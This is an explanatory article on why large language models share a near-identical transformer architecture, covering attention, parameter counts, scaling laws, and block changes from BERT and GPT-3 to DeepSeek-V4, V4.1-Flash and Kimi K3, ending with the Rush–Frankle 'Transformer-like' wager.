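# Why large language models share nearly the same transformer architecture

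## What is a transformer block?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by repeatedly using these probabilities to pick the next word or fragment. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) point out in *Language Models* that next-word prediction is decades old. Nearly all large language models do it with a newer method, the *transformer*, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed at Google for machine translation. A transformer is a tall stack of one repeated unit, the transformer block.

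Language models have kept the transformer block while growing much larger. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google language model whose smaller standard version, BERT-base, has 12 blocks and 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in December 2024, has 61 blocks and 671 billion parameters, about six thousand times as many as BERT-base. Yet in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of open models with updates to April 2026, Raschka still finds DeepSeek V3 "structurally similar" to GPT-2, a model from 2019.

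### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model works on *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and the models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) have one of 50,257. The model first replaces each token with its *embedding*, a learned list of numbers, or vector, which has 768 entries in BERT-base. This length, called the model's *width*, stays the same throughout the stack. The model also adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone does not account for word order. Vaswani and colleagues built their position vectors from sine and cosine waves, and got nearly identical results with learned ones.

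The goal of training is to lower the *loss*. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers report the average, in units called nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. After each batch of text, an optimisation algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

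The arithmetic this takes is the *training compute*, which researchers count in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A short rule gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains where the six comes from. On the forward pass, from text to prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter affected the loss, takes about twice as many operations, or four, which brings the total to six. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues put BERT-base at 1.64 × 10²⁰, about 1/1,900 as many. But they assume 250 billion training tokens for BERT-base,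 and the batch size and step count that Devlin and colleagues report allow for 130 billion at most, so the real gap is probably at least twice as wide.

### One token's way through a block

Suppose that OpenAI's first GPT model, which appeared a few months before BERT and has the same dimensions, receives the text "The nurse filled the syringe and handed it", and that each word is one token. We will follow the vector at the last position, "it".

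The first half of the block is the attention layer. At every position, it multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. Loosely speaking, the query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind of information the position contains, and the value holds the information itself. The layer then takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key of each token so far, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives each token a score, which is higher for a better match. In a well-trained model, "syringe" might score high here. Nobody assigns such roles by hand, but Vaswani and colleagues found that many parts of their trained model's attention layers appeared to track grammar and meaning.

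A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output at "it" is the average of the value vectors under these weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

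Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The number of entries in each query or key is d, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, so a large d would produce very large scores. Softmax would then put almost all the weight on one token, and the gradients used in training would nearly vanish.

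GPT also applies a *mask*, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity so that its weight becomes zero. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token from the training text instead of predicting it.

The layer does all of this 12 times in parallel, with different matrices each time. Each of these 12 *heads* uses queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. A single head produces only one average for each token, which mixes together information from different places. Several narrow heads keep that information separate and take about as much computation as one wide head. The layer joins their outputs end to end, which restores the full width of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix.

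A *residual connection* then adds the attention output to the vector that came in, so each layer only adjusts the vector, and earlier information can pass directly to later layers. *Normalisation* rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread, which keeps its values from drifting over many layers. The 2017 block and BERT normalise after the addition, while GPT-2 and most later models normalise before each layer.

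The second half of the block is the feed-forward layer:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward layer expands each token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, sets the negative ones to zero, and reduces the result back to 768. GPT and BERT use a smoother cut-off called GELU. The layer processes each token separately, using the same matrices at every position. Attention is therefore the only step in the block that moves information from one token to another. A second residual connection and a second normalisation complete the block.

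A block's output vector has the same width as its input vector, so another block can be stacked on top. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by the embedding table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into the prediction.

### What attention costs

In a text of n tokens, each of the n queries is compared with n keys, which gives n² scores. At 512 tokens, the longest text BERT trained on, each head in every layer computes 262,144 scores. At 1,024 tokens, it would compute four times as many. A causal mask saves about half of the work, but the work still grows with the square of the text's length. To speed up training, Devlin and colleagues (2018) ran 90% of BERT's training steps on sequences of only 128 tokens and used the full length for the last 10%.

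"Attention Is All You Need" gives reasons for using attention even though its computation grows with the square of the text length, n. The standard alternative was the recurrent layer, which summarises all earlier tokens in a state of fixed size and updates that state one token at a time. Its computation grows only in proportion to n, but the updates have to run one after another, which leaves parallel hardware underused, and information from the first token must pass through n updates to reach the last. Attention processes all positions of a training text at once and links any two of them in a single step. It also needed less computation for the sentences used in translation work. An attention layer takes on the order of n² × width operations and a recurrent layer n × width², where width is the length of each token's vector, so attention takes fewer operations when n is smaller than the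 width.

In wide models, attention scores add little computation until the context is long. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, the scores for n tokens add a fraction n / (12 × width) to the rest of the forward computation. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and a maximum context of 2,048 tokens, so they add at most about 1.4%, which the rule of six can leave out. At about 147,000 tokens, the scores would take as much computation as everything else together. Even at its shorter context length, GPT-3 reduces this computation by using sparse attention in every other layer, where each token attends to only a selected subset of earlier tokens.

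Attention also uses a lot of memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and because of the mask, a new token cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens. The software therefore stores them in a *KV cache*, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Each token adds one full-width key and one full-width value per layer to the cache. With GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288, that is 2 × 96 × 12,288, or about 2.4 million numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a single conversation filling the 2,048-token window would take almost 10 gigabytes if every layer kept all its keys and values. Many later changes to attention were attempts to shrink this cache. A KV cache doesn't help BERT, because each token's vector there also depends on the tokens that come after it.

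### Counting the parameters

| Model | Blocks | Width | Heads | Feed-forward width | Reading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, base (2017) | 6 + 6 | 512 | 8 | 2,048 | Both ways for the source text, left to right for the translation |
| GPT (2018) | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | Left to right |
| BERT-base (2018) | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | Both ways |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 96 | 12,288 | 96 | 49,152 | Left to right |

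In all four models the feed-forward layer is four times as wide as the rest, and this makes the parameters easy to count. The attention layer has four matrices (for queries, keys, values and output), each with width × width entries. The feed-forward layer has two, each with width × 4 × width entries, so they hold eight times width² between them. Normalisation and the constants b₁ and b₂ add next to nothing. The sum is 12 × width² per block, as Kaplan and colleagues also derive, and for the whole stack:

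parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For BERT-base, the formula gives 12 × 12 × 768², or 85 million parameters. The embedding table adds 30,000 × 768, or 23 million, for a total of 108 million. *schuBERT* (Khetan and Karnin, 2020) reports the same total, which Devlin and colleagues round up to 110 million. For GPT-3, the formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 174 billion, and the embedding table adds only 0.6 billion.

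The formula also shows how little had to change between the two models. GPT-3 has 8 times as many layers as BERT-base and is 16 times as wide, which accounts for all of the 2,048-fold (8 × 16²) growth in the stack's parameters. The formula no longer holds for DeepSeek V3, because its feed-forward layers are mixtures of experts, which consist of many parts. Only a few of these run for each token, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active at a time.

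### Why "BERT-style" is the wrong label

The transformer block comes from a 2017 translation model with two stacks. The encoder read the source sentence in both directions, and the decoder wrote the translation from left to right, with an extra attention layer for consulting the encoder. OpenAI kept only a decoder stack for GPT. Hugging Face's reference page *OpenAI GPT 1* quotes the developers as saying that their work "largely follows the original transformer". People sometimes call this decoder-only design BERT-style, but it didn't originate with BERT, which reads text in both directions.

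BERT came after GPT and used the encoder side. Devlin and colleagues call their implementation "almost identical to the original", and they made BERT-base the same size as GPT so that the two could be compared fairly. The architectural difference is that BERT has no mask, so each token can read the whole text. That would make next-token prediction trivial, so Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals. This worked very well for classifying text and for finding answers in a passage, and BERT-base beat GPT by an average of 4.5 points across the GLUE set of language tests. But BERT is poorly suited to writing text from beginning to end. Today's large language models follow GPT in reading from left to right.

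### The scaling law

Researchers describe how the loss falls as models grow with a fitted formula, a *scaling law*. The most common form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 transformers at Google's DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained transformer of that size falls short of the ideal. The third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A change of architecture can affect only the second and third terms, because E is a property of the text.

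Hoffmann and colleagues' published values for the five constants turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off a chart in the paper, refitted the formula, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made matters worse. Their corrected version is:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

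Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for such a model, of which 0.08 is due to limited size and 0.08 to limited data. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the part due to size falls to 0.06, but the part due to data rises to 0.13, so the total is slightly worse, at 2.01.

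α and β are the *scaling exponents*, and they set how fast each penalty shrinks. At α = 0.348, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21%, and halving it takes about seven times as many parameters. A and B are the *scaling coefficients*, which set how much of a resource a model needs at a given exponent. Suppose that a new design lowers A by 10%. It then performs like an old model with about 35% more parameters, and this advantage is the same at every size. A better exponent is worth more, because the gain grows. Raising α by 0.01 would cut the size penalty by 17% at 100 million parameters and by 24% at a trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues urged designers of future models to aim for higher exponents; whether any change of architecture has delivered one is a separate and disputed matter.

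The exponents also determine how to divide a compute budget between parameters (N) and tokens (D). If compute is 6ND, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, and loss is lowest when N grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). In the corrected fit that power is 0.51, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter. The faulty constants had implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla.

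The constants in the formula depend on the training text and the vocabulary. Papers also count N differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. Embeddings make up less than half a percent of GPT-3 but more than a fifth of BERT-base. The formula also describes the runs it was fitted to better than it predicts much larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs and tested it on larger ones, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

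### Three levels of architecture

The word "architecture" covers at least three different things, and people who disagree about whether it matters are often talking about different ones.

A transformer's architecture can be described at three levels. The broadest is the *skeleton*, a stack of blocks joined by residual connections, in which layers that move information between tokens alternate with layers that process each token separately. The second is the *parts* inside the block, such as the type of attention, the activation function in the feed-forward layer, the position of the normalisation and how the model encodes word order. The third is the *shape*, meaning the number of layers, the model's width, the number of attention heads and the width of the feed-forward layer.

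Evidence about one level does not carry over to another. Kaplan and colleagues' well-known finding that architectural details hardly affect the loss is mostly about a model's shape. With the parameter count held roughly fixed, they found that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. This comparison is not evidence about the effect of replacing attention.

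Khetan and Karnin also studied shape rather than architecture, which they define as everything except the sizes of the matrices. They noted that BERT's layers don't have to be identical, and used an algorithm to trim each layer of BERT-base to its own dimensions. The trimmed model scored 6.6% higher on average than a three-layer BERT with the same number of parameters, and it kept larger feed-forward layers near the top of the stack than near the bottom. Removing nine of twelve layers is a crude way to shrink a model, so the margin probably overstates the method's advantage. Still, the conventional proportions are evidently not the best for a small model.

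A model can replace attention, the most distinctive part of the transformer block, with a recurrent layer while keeping the block's skeleton and other parts. Some would call the result a new architecture and others a modified transformer. The claim that large language models all share nearly the same architecture is safest for the skeleton. It is less accurate for the parts, several of which have changed since 2018, and it was never true of the shape.

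## How much has the block changed since BERT?

Since 2018, developers have replaced nearly every part of the transformer block, usually one or two at a time, but have mostly kept the parts in the same arrangement. The table below compares six models. Llama 3 refers to the 405-billion-parameter version that Meta released in 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it was by far the largest model with downloadable weights when it came out in July 2026.

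| Part | BERT (2018) | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3 (2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LayerNorm, after each layer | LayerNorm, before each layer | RMSNorm, before | RMSNorm, before | RMSNorm, before | RMSNorm, before |
| Activation | GELU | GELU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU with limits | SwiGLU |
| Feed-forward layer | Dense | Dense | Dense | 8 of 256 experts, plus 1 shared | 6 of 384 experts, plus 1 shared | Mixture of experts |
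| Word order | Learned positions | Learned positions | Rotary | Rotary, on part of each vector | Rotary, on part of each vector | None |
| Keys and values | Separate for each head | Separate for each head | 8 sets for 128 heads | One small vector per token, expanded for each head | One vector for several tokens, shared by all heads | As in V3 in 24 layers, fixed-size state in 69 |
| Tokens read | All, in both directions | All earlier ones in half the layers, a subset in the rest | All earlier ones | All earlier ones | Compressed groups, plus the last 128 tokens | All earlier ones in 24 layers, a summary in 69 |
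| Residual connection | Plain | Plain | Plain | Plain | Four parallel streams | Weighted links across layers |

Raschka describes Kimi K3 as a scaled-up version of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear with one new component, so the table lists Kimi Linear's normalisation and activation for K3.

### Normalisation

Write F for either layer of the block, attention or feed-forward. BERT's order, with normalisation last, is

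x ← Norm(x + F(x))

With normalisation first, as in GPT-2 and most later models, it becomes

x ← x + F(Norm(x))

A vector can now pass from the embedding to the last block through additions alone, without being rescaled at every step. This makes deep stacks easier to train.

The normalisation itself has also become simpler. BERT's version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned multiplier and a learned shift to each entry. RMSNorm drops the subtraction and the shift. It divides by the root mean square and keeps only the multiplier g:

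RMSNorm(x) = g · x / √(mean of x²)

With all multipliers at 1 and no shift, LayerNorm turns (4, 2, −1, 3) into (1.07, 0, −1.60, 0.53), and RMSNorm turns it into (1.46, 0.73, −0.37, 1.10). Both keep the vector's size under control, but RMSNorm takes less arithmetic.

Some models now normalise in more places. Google's open model Gemma 4 uses RMSNorm before and after each layer and also normalises queries and keys, as Raschka describes in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. DeepSeek-V4 also normalises its queries and keys just before attention. This helps because dividing the scores by √d keeps them moderate only while the entries of the queries and keys stay near their usual size, and those entries can grow during training.

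### The feed-forward layer

Where BERT's feed-forward layer expands each vector once and applies GELU, SwiGLU expands it twice, with two different matrices, and multiplies the two results entry by entry:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃) W₂

Swish(z) is z divided by 1 + e^(−z), a smooth cut-off much like GELU. The first expansion is a gate that controls how much of each entry in the second gets through. The layer now has three matrices where BERT has two, so designers who want the same parameter count shrink the inner width from 4 times the model's width to 8/3 times. Developers adopted SwiGLU because models using it reached a slightly lower loss at the same size, not because it fixed a known fault in the old layer.

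A drawback of SwiGLU is that it multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input, so a large input can produce a very large output. DeepSeek found that such outliers made training V4 unstable and that limiting both factors removed them. V4 keeps the ungated factor between −10 and 10 and caps the gate at 10, so their product cannot exceed about 100 in size. DeepSeek would also like to replace SwiGLU with a function that needs no exponentials or divisions, which take up time on the chip.

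Mixture of experts is a larger change. In a dense model every parameter runs for every token, so by the rule of six, doubling the parameters doubles the training compute. A mixture of experts runs only some of its parameters for each token, so it can add parameters without a proportional increase in compute. Each feed-forward layer of V4-Pro contains 384 small feed-forward networks, called experts, plus one more that runs for every token. A learned router scores the experts for each token and runs the best six. In the first three layers, DeepSeek instead uses a fixed rule that assigns experts by the token's identity.

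Nearly all of V4-Pro's parameters are in its experts. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 entries, or 66 million parameters in all. With 385 experts in each of 61 blocks, that comes to 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Only 49 billion parameters are active for any one token, so training takes about 1/33 of the compute it would take if all of them were active.

A router can also favour a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their hardware idle. DeepSeek counters this by lowering the scores of overused experts and raising those of underused ones.

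### Word order

BERT's table of learned position vectors has only 512 entries, so BERT can't read a longer text. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, needs no such table. It works inside each attention layer and treats the entries of a query or key as pairs, each pair being an arrow in a plane. At position m, it turns each arrow by an angle of m × θ, with a different θ for each pair. The dot product of a query arrow at position m and a key arrow at position n is then

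|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where φ is the angle between them before the rotation. Only the distance m − n matters. Two words five positions apart get the same score at the start of a text as they would a thousand tokens later, if their queries and keys are otherwise the same.

Rotary encoding has no built-in maximum length, but models must still be trained on long texts. DeepSeek started V4's training on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to 16,000, 64,000 and one million.

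Kimi K3 has no position encoding in any layer, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier-level model built that way. K3 can still determine word order because most of its layers are recurrent and process the tokens in sequence, and the causal mask in the others lets each token attend to a different number of predecessors.

### Keys and values

The next changes were made to shrink the KV cache. GPT-3 stores a separate key and value for every head, or about 2.4 million numbers per token. With *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one set of keys and values but keep their own queries. Llama 3 has 126 blocks with 128 heads each, but only 8 sets of keys and values per block, and each key or value has 128 numbers. Its cache therefore holds 2 × 8 × 128 × 126, or about 258,000 numbers per token. That is about a ninth of what GPT-3 stores, even though Llama 3 has more than twice as many parameters.

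DeepSeek-V3 uses *multi-head latent attention*, which compresses the cache differently. For each token, each block stores one vector of 512 numbers, which learned matrices expand into distinct keys and values for each of the 128 heads. Another 64 numbers encode the rotary position. The 61 blocks together store 576 × 61, or about 35,000, numbers per token, roughly a seventh of Llama 3's figure.

These two methods make each token's entry smaller, but the number of entries still grows by one per layer with every token.

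### Reading fewer tokens

Sliding-window attention compares each token with only a fixed number of recent ones, so the cache stops growing once the window is full, and computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, because each layer after the first reads vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens. With a window of 128 tokens, 20 layers could in theory reach back about 2,560 tokens. The effective reach is much shorter, as DeepSeek (2026) notes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, citing earlier research.

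Most designers combine windowed attention with some way of reaching distant tokens. Gemma 4 has local layers that attend to a window of nearby tokens and global layers that attend to the whole text. The global layers need more memory for long texts, so Google gave them only 4 sets of keys and values, compared with 16 in the local layers.

In sparse attention, each token attends to a selection of tokens from the whole text, so it can reach any distance. GPT-3 already used a fixed selection pattern in every other layer. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 returned to full attention in every layer, so the block has not moved steadily away from the original design. Newer sparse designs learn which tokens to select.

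### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek states that the V4 models "retain the Transformer" architecture, and this is clearly true of their overall structure. V4-Pro has the same 61 blocks and the same width of 7,168 as V3, and it is larger mainly because it has more experts and they are wider. But its attention layers, which alternate between two kinds through most of the stack, work very differently from V3's.

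The first kind is *compressed sparse attention*. Suppose that V4-Pro has a text of one million tokens in its context and is about to write the next one. Each of these layers takes four steps:

1. It compresses the text. Every group of four tokens becomes one entry of 512 numbers, a weighted average over the group and the four tokens before it. The weights are learned and differ for each of the 512 numbers. A million tokens leave 250,000 entries.
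2. It scores every entry with a small extra network, the *indexer*, which has 64 heads with short queries of 128 numbers.
3. It keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores.
4. It applies ordinary softmax attention to those entries and to the last 128 tokens, which it stores uncompressed.

For the current token t and an entry s, the indexer's score is

I(t, s) = Σ wₕ · max(0, qₕ · kₛ)

where the sum runs over the 64 heads, qₕ is a head's query, kₛ is the entry's index key, and wₕ is a weight that the layer computes from the current token.

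The uncompressed window in step 4 gives each token access to its closest neighbours, which usually matter most for predicting the next word. A token cannot read the compressed entry for its own group, because that entry can contain later tokens. Without the window, it would have no access to these neighbours.

The layer attends to 1,152 entries, while full attention would use a million. The indexer still processes all 250,000 compressed entries, so the work per token keeps growing with the length of the text. But for each earlier token, the indexer needs only about 1/64 of the multiplications that full attention with V4-Pro's heads would need, and it does them with four-bit numbers.

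The second kind of layer, *heavily compressed attention*, merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become only about 7,800 entries, so the layer attends to all of them and needs no indexer. Like the first kind, it has a 128-token window.

In both kinds, a single 512-number entry serves as key and value for all 128 heads. This complicates rotary encoding, which V4 applies to the last 64 numbers of each entry. Normally only queries and keys rotate, so values carry no position. Here the values rotate too, which would make the layer's output depend on each entry's absolute position in the text. DeepSeek corrects for this by rotating the output back by the current token's position, so that only the distance between that token and each entry matters.

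V4 also alters the softmax. Standard attention weights always sum to one, so a head has to take in something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. V4 adds a learned constant z for each head to the denominator:

weight = e^score / (sum of all e^score + e^z)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 under the ordinary formula. With z = 3, they give 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the head's contribution shrinks by about two thirds.

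At a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per generated token and 10% of the KV cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. V3.2 already selected which tokens to read but did not merge them. DeepSeek estimates that V4's cache is about 2% of the size required by a common form of grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values.

The evidence on quality is weaker. The smaller model, V4-Flash, beat V3.2 on most benchmarks before any fine-tuning, despite having fewer parameters. But this was not a controlled comparison, and DeepSeek credits better data and training methods along with the architecture. The result shows that a model with compressed and sparse attention can be very good, but not whether full attention on the same data would have been better. DeepSeek also trained V4-Flash with dense attention for the first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro for longer. It introduced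 the selection step of sparse attention only when the training sequences reached 64,000 tokens.

### What V4.1-Flash changed

DeepSeek trained its next model, V4.1-Flash, with sparse attention from the first step, skipping that dense stage. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main stack and no longer uses heavily compressed attention. The first two of its 40 layers use only a sliding window, and the other 38 combine the window with a revised form of compressed sparse attention.

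The main novelty is that most layers reuse results from earlier ones. Only 4 of those 38 layers compute their own long-range keys and values. Another 4 reuse an earlier layer's keys and values but make a new selection of which entries to read, and the remaining 30 reuse the earlier selection as well. Every layer still computes its own queries and keeps its own sliding window.

The resulting cache takes 890 bytes per token, the figure that DeepSeek reports, while GPT-3 would need about 4.7 million at two bytes per number. Three of the four layers that store entries are in the lower half of the stack and store one entry for every two tokens. The fourth is in the upper half and stores one for every token, which brings the total to 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes: 256 for its 512 four-bit numbers, 32 for scaling factors and 68 for an index key. The 890 bytes leave out the sliding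 windows, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text.

V4.1-Flash also splits its stack into two halves of 20 layers each, which DeepSeek calls a causal encoder and a decoder. The decoder's long-range keys and values come from the output of layer 20. When processing a prompt, the model therefore needs to run only the last 128 tokens through the decoder, to fill the sliding windows. This nearly halves the computation for reading. About 8 billion parameters are active per token while the model reads a prompt, and 16 billion while it writes. The translation model of 2017 also had an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder attended in both directions, whereas every layer of V4.1-Flash has a causal mask.

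A change to the indexer further reduces the computation needed for long texts. In the decoder, only the first layer scores the entire text. It selects up to 16,384 promising positions, and the later indexers search only those. Increasing the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter.

V4.1-Flash adds large tables of learned vectors, called Engram, which have no counterpart in BERT's block. At two points in the stack, the model looks up the most recent two, three and four tokens in these tables and feeds in the result. The tables hold another 196 billion parameters and let the model retrieve facts about common word sequences without computing them.

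DeepSeek reports that before fine-tuning, V4.1-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters. But DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash on more tokens (45 trillion, against 33 trillion for V4-Pro) and a different mix of data, so the architecture can't be the only reason for the result.

### What the closed laboratories disclose

The table omits the strongest closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, because their developers don't appear to have disclosed the models' number of layers or type of attention. Developers have to disclose a model's architecture only when they release its weights, because nobody could run the weights without knowing the architecture.

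Google and OpenAI have disclosed only partial or outdated information about their models' architectures. Google describes its Gemini 2.5 models, from 2025, as sparse mixtures of experts, but that covers only the feed-forward layers of an older generation, and Gemini 4 may differ. OpenAI last described a flagship model in detail with GPT-3. In 2023 it called GPT-4 a Transformer-style model and withheld its size. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under EU rules, states that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, is not a modification of an earlier model. OpenAI was therefore free to change the architecture, but the statement isn't evidence that it did. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document a model's architecture and parameter count for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but not for the public.

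The claim that large language models are nearly the same is therefore about open models. It may well be true of closed models too, since researchers move between laboratories and read the same papers, but this is an inference.

### How much is still the same?

The block's basic structure has lasted among open models, and all six in the table have it, but it has become looser. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both use a more elaborate residual connection. In V4.1-Flash, 30 of the 40 layers depend on keys, values and selections from other layers, so the stack no longer consists of self-contained, interchangeable blocks.

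Most of BERT's parts have been replaced. GPT-3 matches BERT in five of the table's seven rows, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro matches it in none. The attention layer still averages values using softmax weights, which is its central operation, but what goes into that operation and how much of it the model performs have changed. Most changes to the block are meant to reduce the computing resources needed for a large model or a long text. Only a few, such as SwiGLU, are mainly meant to lower the loss at a given model size.

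Designs still vary as much as ever in shape, such as the number of layers, which was never fixed. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and V4.1-Flash, with about a fifth of K3's parameters in its main stack, has 40.

Some models have now given up attention in most layers. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which despite its name is a form of linear attention and so a recurrent layer. The other 24 use full attention. Raschka finds that in K3.1 Pro, which followed in November 2026, Moonshot replaced those 24 with sparse attention that reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time, leaving no full attention in the model. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists other recent hybrids of recurrent and attention layers, including Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba.

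### A wager on "Transformer-like"

Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, interviewed by Potts (2022) in *Podcast episode*, described preparing a talk on what had changed in transformers in five years. Rush concluded that nothing important in the core structure had changed and that code from 2017 would still look familiar. The talk was part of what led to a bet with Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art on most benchmarks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it. Rush hoped that a small laboratory would come up with something radically new, but expected to lose.

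As of 5 December 2026, the wager ends in less than four weeks. Its website offers little help in settling it. Rush created the site's code on 2 March 2022 and, as of June 2025, had last changed it on 3 March 2022, according to ecosyste.ms' *transformers-bet* (2022). Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the wager, quotes the proposition, but one trader there complains that the linked page contains no details. Another trader, who asked Rush about mixtures of experts, reports that they count as transformers as long as the experts do.

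Whether Kimi K3 counts as "Transformer-like" depends on the missing definition. If the term requires only alternating layers and residual connections, K3 qualifies, but so would a model with no attention at all, and Rush could hardly win. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a market on a different question, uses a narrower test that requires attention to be the main way information moves between tokens. K3 passes that test too, because linear attention counts. If most layers must use softmax attention, K3 fails, with 24 out of 93, while DeepSeek-V4 passes. If every layer must use full attention, DeepSeek-V4 fails too, but so does GPT-3, so people in 2022 can't have meant a definition that strict.

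Rush anticipated some of this. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate output by gradually removing noise, Rush was unsure whether one built mostly from transformer blocks would count and said he would have to consult Frankle.

The stricter definitions are also hard to apply because the models that lead most benchmarks are closed, and Rush and Frankle would need to know architectural details that the developers keep secret. Every current leader would probably meet the loosest definition.

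Forecasters have mostly sided with Frankle, but with very different confidence. On a nearly identical Metaculus question (2024), 19 forecasters put the probability at 98% in November 2025. Manifold's market on the wager stood at 64% in April 2026. Noise in small markets and the five months between the figures may explain part of the gap. Some of it probably also reflects doubt about the definition, since one Manifold trader had asked how the wager would treat hybrid models.

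## Do scaling laws make the choice of architecture matter less?

Scaling laws seem to offer a reason not to bother with new architectures. In the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, a new design can change the coefficients A and B or the exponents α and β, and only a better exponent brings a gain that grows with the model. If all good designs share their exponents, the argument against searching for new ones runs as follows:

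1. A better design can only lower a coefficient.
2. A lower coefficient is worth a fixed compute multiplier, which is the factor by which a change reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss.
3. Training budgets grow by far more than any such factor within a few years.
4. A laboratory therefore gains more by enlarging a design it already knows than by searching for a new one, and takes less risk.

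### What a fixed multiplier is worth

Suppose that the data exponent β is 0.22 and that a new design lowers B by 10%. To bring the data term down to the same value as before, the new design needs D′ tokens in place of D, where

0.9B / D′^0.22 = B / D^0.22

This gives D / D′ = 0.9^(−1/0.22), or about 1.6, so the new design needs 1.6 times fewer tokens. By the rule of six, a model of the same size then takes 1.6 times less compute. The multiplier is still 1.6 if the developer chooses a new split of the budget between parameters and tokens, because it depends only on β and the change in B.

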